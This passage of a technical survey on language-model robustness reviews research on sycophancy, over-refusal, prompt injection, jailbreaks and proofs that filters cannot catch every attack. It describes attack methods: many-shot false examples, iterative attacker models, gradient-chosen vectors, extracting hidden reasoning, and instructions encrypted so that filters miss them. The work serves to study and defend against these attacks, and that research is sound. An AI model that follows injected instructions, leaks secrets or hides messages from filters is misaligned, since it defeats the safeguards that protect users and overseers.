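A model can resist false claims by ignoring what users tell it, and most tests wouldn't detect this. Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training to make models less likely to accept users' wrong answers. With BCT, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, did not fall, and it rose by about two standard errors in two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters. But the test questions contained either a wrong suggestion or none, so a model that had learned to ignore right suggestions too would have scored just as well.

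*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for this with 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. A simulated user then tentatively offered the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, raised this to between 64.8% and 79.6% while still reducing sycophancy, so the low rates were at least partly due to the simpler training.

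Bayes' rule shows what a better defence would need to do. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model is 90% sure of A. If someone who is right 70% of the time says that the answer is B, the odds in favour of A become

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 3.9

Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is A rather than B, and a source then tells it the answer is B. If the source is right 70% of the time, A is still 79% likely, so the model should keep its answer. If the source is right 95% of the time, A is only 32% likely, and the model should switch to B. A sycophantic model might switch in both cases. Making it trust every claim less could stop it from switching in the first case, but could also make it wrongly keep A in the second, so a good defence has to make the model better at judging sources.

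Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with instructions and, on open models, with steering, which adjusts a model's activations as it runs. Both of these simple defences made the models less likely to accept a user's suggestion, but also less likely to accept the same suggestion from a reliable source. The two effects were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

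They also looked for a cause inside two small open models. In each, they zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy, about one in ten million of the model's weights. Scores on general tests barely changed, but the models accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, even when the corrections were right. When the researchers instead selected the 1,000 weights that most supported belief in reliable sources, about a third were also in the first set. The two behaviours therefore depend partly on the same weights. The researchers suggest that targeted training could separate them, but they didn't test this.

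Training can also fail in the opposite direction, by making models agree with users who are wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too, because a model could fit the training examples equally well by checking the answer or by simply agreeing. Similarly, if users are always wrong in the training examples, a model can fit them by ignoring the user. Including both right and wrong suggestions would penalise both simply agreeing with the user and ignoring them.

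*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how long a reply the model may write. With room to reason, a model can use even an uninformative challenge as a cue to find its own mistake. A test that allows only short replies may therefore make the trade-off look worse than it is in normal use.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

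*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says in its definition of the safety tax that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" reduce general performance. In support, it cites studies in which performance still fell slightly despite methods designed to limit the loss. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), considers similar evidence but recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable, because the studies use different training methods and measure different things.

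Measuring the trade-off with one training method can't settle whether it is inherent, because another method may do better on both scores, as happened at Anthropic in 2022. Showing that it is inherent would require an argument that covers every method.

For reasoning and general knowledge, the evidence suggests that poor data and over-training cause most of the loss. The larger Anthropic models lost nothing on standard tests, the worst damage in the 2023 runs came after most of the gain in resistance, and better examples recovered much of the lost reasoning. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) offers some theoretical support. It analyses the reverse problem, keeping a safe model safe while teaching it a new skill, and proves that the trade-off improves when the safety data and the skill data overlap. Timing may also matter, since *Alignment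 Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic data to a model's original training to encourage good behaviour and found only a marginal effect on general abilities.

Some over-refusal, however, is unavoidable if a model must also refuse everyone who intends harm. Suppose a hundred people send an identical question about a drug dose and one of them means to poison someone. If the model knows nothing else about them, it can't refuse only that person. Better training can't remove this conflict, though more information about the user might. The same problem arises with an unsupported claim about a subject the model knows nothing about, because the claim could be a correction or a lie.

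This argument doesn't apply to adversarial arithmetic, because the model can work out that 2 + 2 = 4. It also doesn't justify refusing to explain how to kill a frozen program, because the request is clearly harmless from its text alone. In such cases a model could in principle become more robust without losing anything. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can improve both accuracy and robustness. Separate filters leave the model's abilities intact but cost money to run.

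The hardening methods with the fewest side effects have so far left many attacks working, so it is harder to say how much a model's other abilities would suffer as it approached full robustness. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT had no significant side effects but let more than a third of jailbreaks through, while BCT stopped most of those but made the model refuse more harmless requests. If the remaining attacks look more and more like ordinary requests, each further reduction in successful attacks could require more refusals than the last.

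## Experiments on checking and longer reasoning at answer time

A developer can also use more computation on each answer without changing the model's weights, either by having a second model check the answer or by letting the model reason longer before it replies.

### A second model that revises the answer

Freeman and colleagues tested answer checking on adversarial arithmetic. After the target model answered, they gave PaLM 2-L, a larger model, the query, the answer and a "constitution", a short list of rules that override any other instructions. PaLM 2-L had to revise the answer if it broke the rules and repeat it otherwise. Three of the six rules are about not harming or deceiving people. The other three, which suit the task much better, require the model to reject requests to depart from the facts, ignore confusing details, and trust its own knowledge over any detail that contradicts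 it.

Revision made the unhardened PaLM 2-S almost as accurate as the hardened version, without anyone having to find attacks first. Some of this gain may have come from the size of the reviser, PaLM 2-L, since a larger model could have worked out the sum itself. Having PaLM 2-L answer the same questions directly, under the same rules, would separate the effect of revision from the effect of model size.

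The same procedure made the hardened model less accurate. Freeman and colleagues leave the reason as an open question, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen. Let a be the share of first answers that are wrong, c the chance that the reviser corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. After revision, the share of wrong answers is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)b

Suppose the reviser corrects 90% of wrong answers (c) and spoils 4% of right ones (b). Revision then lowers a model's error rate from 60% to 7.6%, but raises a hardened model's from 2% to 4.1%, because nearly all of the hardened model's answers were already right and the reviser spoils some of them. With these numbers, revision helps only if the first model is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

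Revision also adds computation and delay to every answer, including those given to people who aren't attackers. To succeed, an attacker's text now has to get a wrong answer past both models.

### Longer reasoning on sums

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, so it can notice a mistake before it answers. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning protects a model from attacks (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied only how much reasoning effort they requested, without training the models against the attacks.

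The attacker could write anything between two tags, and the prompt instructed the model to ignore it. The model had to add two numbers, multiply two numbers, or solve a problem from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The numbers have four digits according to some of the paper's captions, but two in its text and printed examples. For each task, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7.

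One attack filled the space between the tags with many worked examples that all ended in the kind of wrong answer the attacker wanted. In another, a smaller reasoning model wrote an attack, received a description of how the target had responded, and tried again, up to 25 times. PIRS, by contrast, does not use rejected attempts to guide later ones. To make the target answer 42, the attacker model wrote a fake error notice in one attempt and listed the numbers from 1 to 41 in another.

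Attacks succeeded more often with more examples or attempts, but for a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the target model reasoned for longer. The paper prints o1's reasoning about 66 × 53 after examples that all ended in 42. The reasoning mentions the option of following the pattern, then returns to the instruction to ignore the tagged text and calculates the product, 3,498.

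Sometimes a little reasoning made the attack more successful before further reasoning made it less so. This happened when the attacker wanted seven times the right answer, and Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning the model couldn't do what the attacker asked. The success rate can be written as

s = u × v

where u is the chance that the model is able to carry out the attacker's task and v is the chance that it goes along with it. Suppose that u rises from 20% to 80% to 100% as reasoning increases, while v falls from 90% to 60% to 2%. The attack then succeeds 18%, 48% and finally 2% of the time. A test that compared only the first two settings would wrongly suggest that reasoning always makes the model easier to attack.

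As with PIRS, success near zero within 25 attempts doesn't rule out a low failure rate that a longer search would expose.

The researchers also tried a much stronger attack that needs white-box access. They used gradients to choose vectors and fed them into the model in place of words. More reasoning helped against this attack in nearly all the tasks, but with enough unrestricted vectors the attack succeeded almost every time. The models did worst when the real problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy, such as making the model write 42.

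In a test closer to ordinary use, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained instructions to output a particular word instead. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. Students in a Harvard class ran a small, informal experiment with the later o3-mini and also found that attacks meant to make the model answer 42 worked less often when it reasoned more.

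### Clear rules and unclear ones

Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models against misuse requests, which ask for help with something harmful. When the attacker model could reword such a request up to 25 times, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues blame the failures more on the rules than on the model's reasoning. The attacker model usually began by removing any sign of a harmful purpose from the request. OpenAI's policies may allow an answer to the reworded request, but the automated grader compared the answer with the original request and could still count it as harmful. In another test, the grader marked a response as a failure because it described how people had plagiarised academic work in the past, although nothing in the description was illegal.

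The researchers compare the rules to a law and the model to a judge. More time can help a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it can't settle questions the law leaves open. Rules must exist for the model to follow, the model must have learned them or been given them, and it must be able to tell instructions apart from other text and apply the rules to cases unlike those in its training. The researchers claim that longer reasoning helps only with applying the rules. In the arithmetic tests, the tags and the instruction to ignore them met the other three requirements.

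This explains well why arithmetic and misuse requests differ, but it doesn't show that the answers to misuse requests are harmless. An answer that breaks no rule may still help someone do damage, in which case the rule is inadequate and more reasoning won't fix it. If the answer is useless to a criminal, the grader was wrong to count it as a failure by the model. An attack success rate can't distinguish these cases, and Zaremba and colleagues say that even people often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

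Longer reasoning did help in some tests with harmful requests. The researchers combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of responses to each request. These averages improved almost steadily as the o1 models reasoned for longer.

The researchers also had forty people attack o1-preview. These testers, who did not know how much the model was reasoning, found 20 working prompts at each of five reasoning levels. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

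| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per working prompt | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

If the attempts were independent, each average in the first row has a standard error of about a fifth of its value. The lowest and highest levels probably do differ, but the middle three are too close to rank. Even the full difference only doubles the attacker's work, which is a small obstacle to someone who can automate the attempts.

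In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar division between clear and unclear rules in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of each model's reasoning at values from 100 to 16,000 tokens, stopping the model when it reached the limit or adding the word "Wait" to make it continue if it finished early.

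In one test, the prompt told the model to ignore any instructions inside a document. Alibaba's QwQ-32B did so about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. When the rule was to keep a key secret, its success rose from about 60% to 80%. However, longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every length. Wu and colleagues also suggest ambiguity as a possible reason. But a clear rule wasn't enough to bring QwQ-32B's failures close to zero, since it followed the wrong instruction a quarter of the time even with 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

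### Weaknesses that reasoning adds

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reveal something it should keep secret. Suppose that each token of reasoning has at least a probability p of revealing it, given that nothing before it has. Wu and colleagues point out that after L tokens, the chance of a leak is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

This is the same formula as for repeated attempts, with tokens in place of attempts. If p is exactly one in 10,000, the chance is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

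Wu and colleagues scored only the reasoning, not the final answer. For R1-Qwen-14B, a DeepSeek model, the share of cases in which the reasoning contained no sign of an injected instruction fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to under 20% with 16,000. This matters if an attacker can read the reasoning, as with open models and some commercial services.

That fall overstates the danger, because a model may mention an instruction to reject it, as o1 did with the answer 42. Wu and colleagues accept that the attacker usually cares only about the final answer in such cases. But an attacker who sees a secret key in the reasoning has already succeeded. On the test with secret keys, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell by roughly 60% as its reasoning grew longer. Reasoning about a harmful request can also contain dangerous details, even if the final answer is a refusal.

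Providers can hide the reasoning, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least 10 times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop a model from taking harmful actions while it reasons. The model may not be able to undo an action such as sending an email, even if it corrects the mistaken thought before it answers. When the researchers let models call simulated tools during their reasoning, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with a 100-token limit on reasoning, but in only about 87% with an 8,000-token limit.

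An attacker can also try to change how long the model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. They note that a provider could watch for unusually short reasoning.

At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length. The extra reasoning may not have caused these failures, since hard cases may both take longer and go wrong more often. But the researchers also saw attacks that distracted the model into long, useless reasoning. More reasoning can therefore help on average without helping in every case.

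More recent work suggests that the effect also varies between models. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) found that the effect of attacks aimed at the reasoning itself depends on the target model. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen-Flash made attacks more successful in nearly all the scenarios tested, and suggests that the model became better at carrying out the attacker's task without becoming better at recognising the attack. In the formula for the initial rise on sums, this would mean that u went up while v stayed about the same.

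### Whether the model must already be robust

Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning helped much less against attacks on images than against attacks on sums. They showed o1-v, a version of o1 that can read images, pictures that other researchers had altered slightly to fool Google's Bard. More reasoning reduced the attack success rate only from about 46% to 39%.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. It predicts that extra computation at answer time helps more when the parts of the attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. However long a model reasons about a rule, it can't apply the rule correctly if the attack has already distorted its perception of the input. Training on attacked images makes such inputs more familiar, so models that are already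 robust should gain the most from further computation.

They tested this on three related models that read both images and text. The researchers used gradients to alter each image step by step until the model misnamed the shape, colour or texture of an object. As a defence, they added a true description of the object and told the model to trust it if it conflicted with the image. To use more computation, they repeated the description up to five times. The table below gives the average number of steps the attack needed with no description and with five copies of it. Large changes were limited to 64 on a brightness scale of 255, and small changes to 16.

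| Model | Earlier training on attacked images | Large changes: none → five | Small changes: none → five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 → 7.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 → 9.2 | 18.8 → 27.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 25.4 → 63.2 | No success in 100 steps |

The defence helped the heavily trained model by far the most. The lightly trained model gained little against large changes but noticeably more against small ones, which are closer to its training examples. Both results fit the hypothesis, but repeating a sentence in the prompt is only a loose substitute for reasoning.

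McDonald and colleagues then had models answer questions about the altered pictures from the o1-v test, with or without writing out their reasoning. Writing it out raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the model with no training on attacks, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the heavily trained one. The researchers stress that only the last two gains were statistically significant. But with only 200 pictures, the largest and smallest gains differ by nine pictures, which is weak evidence that the models benefit by different amounts.

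Larger models provide better evidence. Without training on attacked pictures, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained only half a point on attacked pictures and five points on the originals, while Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gained 5 points on attacked pictures and 10.5 on the originals. In a model trained to reason at length, thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved robustness only after the researchers had trained its image-reading component on attacked pictures.

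It is less clear whether the hypothesis holds for text. It would explain why reasoning works well against plain English arguments about sums, since models have read many English arguments. But the vectors that Zaremba and colleagues fed directly into o1 were quite unlike ordinary text, and reasoning still helped against them in nearly all the tasks. In the 2023 experiment, revision helped the untrained model and harmed the hardened one, the opposite of what the hypothesis would suggest, but that isn't a fair test because a different model did the revising and the hardened model had little room to improve. A proper test on text would need to measure, before the attack, how close an input is to the training data, because otherwise the hypothesis can be made to fit almost any result.

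*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models through material the models read while doing a task. Robustness depended more on the model's family and training than on its general capability. This offers some indirect support for the view that training matters, but it doesn't show whether the better-trained models gained more from reasoning.

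### Results on newer models

Two later studies found that reasoning helped against harmful requests, but by very different amounts. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response rose from 98.45% to 99.06% when Claude Opus 4.1 used extended thinking, Anthropic's name for longer reasoning. The high starting rate left little room for improvement.

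*Safety Paradox* (2026) tested a jailbreak that worked almost every time when models answered without reasoning. When GPT-5 reasoned for an average of about 600 tokens, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 99.0% to 33.7%. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, it fell to zero at the highest reasoning effort. Google's Gemma 4 26B used more than 1,600 tokens, but the rate fell only from 98.8% to 76.3%, so the number of tokens alone doesn't determine how much a model benefits.

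Attacks on another model in the study succeeded about 95% of the time at every effort setting. That model used only about 120 tokens at each setting, so the result is little evidence of how longer reasoning would have affected the attacks. The OpenAI results show that reasoning can protect against some harmful requests, although it did not in the 25-attempt test of 2025. The attacks differed between the two, and reasoning may help more when a disguised request still clearly breaks a rule.

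For instructions hidden in material that a model reads while operating a computer, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, gives these success rates for a single attempt:

| Model | Standard thinking | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.39% | 0.43% |

Extended thinking changed each attack success rate by at most a sixth, while the rates for Opus 4.6 were more than 40 times those for Mythos Preview. VentureBeat reported from the Opus 4.6 system card that, even with extended thinking, attacks on the model succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts when Anthropic's additional safeguards were off.

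Attacks through a web browser gave a slightly different result for the later Claude Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reported that, with safeguards on, these attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts when the model was thinking and in none when it wasn't. This small difference is weak evidence that thinking made the model more vulnerable, but there was no sign that thinking helped.

Differences between developers' models are also larger than the effect of extended thinking in that table. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching models may therefore improve a system's robustness more than making the current model think for longer.

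Longer reasoning adds time and expense to every query, whereas a developer pays for most hardening once. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a developer can at least adjust the amount of reasoning to the task and use more where a mistake would be serious. Even without an attacker, more reasoning doesn't always improve results. In tests of factual knowledge, Anthropic found that extended thinking helped its models, but pushing Opus 4.6 to reason harder produced more wrong answers as well as more right ones, and lowered its overall score.

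## What has been proved about the limits of robustness

Experiments can show that a particular defence fails, but they can't show that every future defence will fail. Three groups of researchers have tried to prove that attacks must exist. Each proof starts from a simplified mathematical description of a model or a filter, and how far it applies to real systems depends on how accurately that description fits them.

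### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a model learns from many sources, some of which contain bad behaviour. They divide the model into two parts, so that the probability of a text s is

P(s) = w P₋(s) + (1 − w) P₊(s)

P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and w is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone writes a prompt. After the prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the ill-behaved part a new weight:

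w′ = w P₋(s) / [w P₋(s) + (1 − w) P₊(s)]

Suppose a model learned from a vast number of correct sums and a few pages of deliberately false ones, and the false pages have a weight of one in a million. An attacker fills the prompt with false sums, each ten times as probable under the false pages as under the rest.

| False sums in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
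| 3 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 99% |

After eight false sums, the model continues almost exactly as the false pages would. If the developer had first trained the weight down to one in a billion, the attacker would need only three more false sums to get the same result.

Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. Their theorem needs w to be above zero, and it needs the ill-behaved part to keep an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. It also needs the two parts to stay distinguishable. In a text drawn from the ill-behaved part, each new sentence must add more than some fixed amount d, on average, to log(P₋/P₊), however long the text already is. Then for any ε above zero, there is a prompt of about

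(1/d) × [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. In the example, d is log 10, or about 2.3, and with ε = 0.1 the formula gives eight sentences.

The proof uses the fact that if texts of n sentences from the ill-behaved part have an average log-ratio above dn, at least one of them has a log-ratio above dn. A long enough text of this kind makes up for the ill-behaved part's starting weight, however small that weight is.

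Several common defences only lengthen the prompt that the attacker needs. If the developer draws N responses and shows the user the best one, the required length grows by log(N)/d, so choosing the best of 100 adds two false sums in the example. Protective instructions at the start of the prompt increase the required length roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's good replies become part of the prompt and give more weight to the model's well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more in total.

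The theorem applies only to models with an ill-behaved part that persists, and a behaviour can have a probability above zero without such a part. Consider a machine that ignores its prompt and gives a wrong sum at random once in 10,000 answers. No prompt can make it err more often. Its chance of giving n wrong answers in a row is 10^(−4n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a part that always answers wrongly can't have a fixed weight above zero. Language models do respond to what they have read, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular fault forms a persistent part.

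Wolf and colleagues tested this on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained for safety. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a model, so they approximated it by training a copy to show the bad side of a trait they call agreeableness. They then prompted the original with sentences the copy had written. The original's average behaviour turned bad after a few sentences, close to the three they had estimated from their formula. A protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiment supports their account of how prompts work, though only for fairly mild behaviours in a model from 2023.

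They also found that d was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to trigger. Suppose that training cuts w from one in a thousand to one in a million, which doubles log(1/w). If d also doubles, the prompt length given by the formula falls slightly, because log(1/w)/d stays the same and the other two terms are halved.

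Limiting prompt length may not prevent these attacks, because the formula gives a length at which some prompt is sure to work, and shorter prompts may work too. The theorem concerns only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will give a complete harmful answer.

### An attacker with limited reach

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, give a reason why training usually leaves bad answers possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers maximise a reward for good answers minus a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, p₀. The best solution gives the answer y to prompt x with probability

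p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z

where R is the reward, β sets the size of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential of a finite reward is never zero, so every answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards.

The theorem divides each prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, such as "Tell me how to". The attacker can change only the query. For each concept, the model might respond with any of n texts, some harmful and some safe. The probabilities of these n texts define a point in a geometric shape called a simplex. The attack succeeds if the harmful texts have a total probability of at least p. The attacker then needs at most 1/p responses on average to get a harmful one.

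Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can move this point by at most a distance ε. They prove that an attack succeeds with probability at least

1 − γₛ [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a increases with the number of harmful texts. γₛ measures how concentrated the trained models are in the part of the safe region that the attacker can't reach, compared with a uniform distribution over the simplex. The probability is over the models that training might produce.

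The proof compares volumes. There are far more ways to write a harmful answer than safe answers developers can supply. The harmful region therefore takes up most of the simplex, and most of the rest is within ε of it.

Training doesn't scatter models evenly, though. Suppose there are 1,001 possible texts, of which 100 are harmful, and p is 5%. The region where one particular refusal has a probability above 99.9% makes up only 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of the simplex. If training always puts the model there, and rewording can raise the probability of harmful texts by only one percentage point, γₛ is at least 10³⁰⁰⁰. The formula then gives a very large negative number, which guarantees nothing.

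Su and colleagues state that the theorem applies only to models that are not concentrated in an extremely safe area, but developers aim for near-certain refusal. Whether an attack exists then depends on how far rewording a prompt can shift a real model's responses, which the theorem takes as given. The jailbreak experiments described earlier suggest that rewording can shift some models' responses a long way.

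The analysis also led to a modest improvement in training. For harmful prompts, the new method's penalty uses the earlier model's response to a safer version of the prompt instead of its response to the original. Across eleven kinds of test, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench, another such collection. The model's helpfulness score was 6.6, compared with 6.8 for ordinary training.

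### Filters that compute less than the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a separate program in front of it to reject harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that such a filter can fail completely if it does far less computation than the model. They show that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is some language model, and some way of writing prompts that make it misbehave, for which no such filter can tell the bad prompts from the harmless ones.

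The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one kind, the solver squares a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two primes. If the starting number is 2 and n is 55, ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024 and leave a remainder of 16. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can use a smaller power. They divide 1,024 by (5 − 1)(11 − 1) = 40, keep the remainder, 24, and find that 2²⁴ also leaves 16. With very large primes and very many squarings, this shortcut saves nearly all the work. The assumption is that anyone who doesn't know the primes must do the squarings one after another.

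Suppose an attacker wants to hide the message "make every sum one too high". The attacker encrypts it with the puzzle's solution as the key, and makes the puzzle and the encrypted message look like random digits. A language model uses random digits to choose its tokens, so the attacker supplies these digits instead and has the model write a harmless-looking prompt. The target model in the proof recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the message. A filter that could distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one would also be a fast way to distinguish the puzzle from random digits, which the proof assumes does not exist.

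Ball and colleagues designed this target model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may seem contrived. They argue that an outside body without access to a model's weights needs a filter that works for every possible model, and one counterexample is enough to show that no such filter exists. A developer filtering prompts for one model is in a different position, because the theorem doesn't show that this model has a comparable weakness. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem by presenting it as applying to any filter-based system.

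The difference in computation also has to be large. Ball and colleagues describe it as usually a gap between t steps and tᶜ steps, for some c between 0 and 1. If c were ½ and solving the puzzle took 10¹² steps, the theorem would cover filters that take up to about a million steps, but not one that took 10¹⁰, a hundredth as many as the solver. Ball and colleagues point out that real filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4 with about 12 billion parameters, are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Whether such a difference is large enough depends on c.

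They also tried 1,097 known jailbreak prompts on two older filters. About 34% got past Llama Guard 2, and 79% got past Google's ShieldGemma. Better training might help the filters catch these prompts, so the rates are weak evidence for a limit that no training can overcome.

In the proof about prompts, the target model writes its harmful answer openly, so a second filter could look for harm in the output. Another theorem covers such output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. In that proof, the model hides a message in its output, and the output counts as harmful because of what someone would find after solving a puzzle that would take the filter far too long to solve. This is meant to represent harm that becomes apparent only later. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They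 note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, such as a program that checks whether 2 + 2 = 4.

The abstract of an earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives equal prominence to filtering prompts and filtering outputs. The main claim in the later abstract covers only prompt filters with less computation than the model. The later version still includes the output theorem, as a result about one "natural setting", and its conclusion limits the claim to output filters that are computationally weaker than the environment in which people use the output.

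The earlier version also contains two theorems about filters that can run for any polynomial amount of time, a much larger class. Those theorems assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a public key, and the main text of the later version omits them. Both versions conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. The theorem about prompts is narrower than that conclusion, since it doesn't rule out a filter that uses as much computation as the model.

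### An attack may exist that nobody can find

A single input that makes a model fail is enough to rule out full robustness, but an attacker still has to find it. Suppose a model adds correctly except after one sequence of twenty tokens. The model isn't fully robust, but there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

Ordinary encryption also depends on the difference between an attack existing and anyone being able to carry it out. Trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys would break 128-bit encryption, but it is still secure because nobody can try that many. Sometimes, though, one person knows where the weakness is. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how someone who trains a classifier for a client can hide a backdoor in it. Anyone who knows the secret change to make to an input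 can then get any classification they want.

Wolf and colleagues prove that attacks exist, and also that most texts drawn from the ill-behaved part will work if they are long enough. In the example with false sums, sixteen sums would be enough if they all pointed to the false pages about equally strongly. An attacker can't draw from the ill-behaved part directly, but the Llama 2 experiment shows that a stand-in can work. An attacker model that writes false arguments for PIRS is a similar stand-in, though nobody knows in advance how good it is.

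Su and colleagues' theorem assumes that the attacker can find rewordings that move the model by ε, so it doesn't measure how hard they are to find. The 1/p figure counts only the responses needed after that. LIAR's bound, described earlier, has a similar gap because it depends on how often the attacker model writes nearly optimal prompts.

The attack in Ball and colleagues' proof about prompts is easy to carry out, because writing the bad prompt takes about as long as writing a harmless one and the attacker needs no secret from the model's developer. But this applies to the model they constructed. None of these proofs gives the number of queries needed to break a particular commercial model, so that number has to come from experiments.

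### Passing the sum to a calculator

Wolf and colleagues' conclusion applies to training that makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it. Sometimes a developer can remove it. For example, if a language model sends every sum to a calculator, the calculator returns 4 when it receives 2 + 2, whatever misleading text surrounded the question. For this step w is zero, so log(1/w) is infinite, and the theorem no longer guarantees that some prompt will cause a mistake.

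The language model still has to read the question. A model fooled by the "philosophize" attack, which treats 2 as if it could stand for 3, might send 2 + 3 to the calculator, which would correctly return 5. The model could also receive the right result but report a different one. If it sends the right sum with probability r and reports the result faithfully with probability c, the final answer is right with probability about r × c. A calculator prevents mistakes in carrying digits, but if an attack lowers r to 60%, the system will be right at most about 60% of the time. The theorem can apply again to whatever part of the model tends to misread questions.

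A developer could remove these steps too by writing an ordinary program that accepts only two whole numbers with a plus sign between them and prints their sum. Apart from programming errors, the program is fully robust, because it rejects any input that contains an argument. However, it also rejects questions written in words, such as one about apples. The guarantee depends on a narrow set of permitted inputs and an exact definition of a right answer, and general-purpose models have neither.

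### Why image classifiers were easier to study

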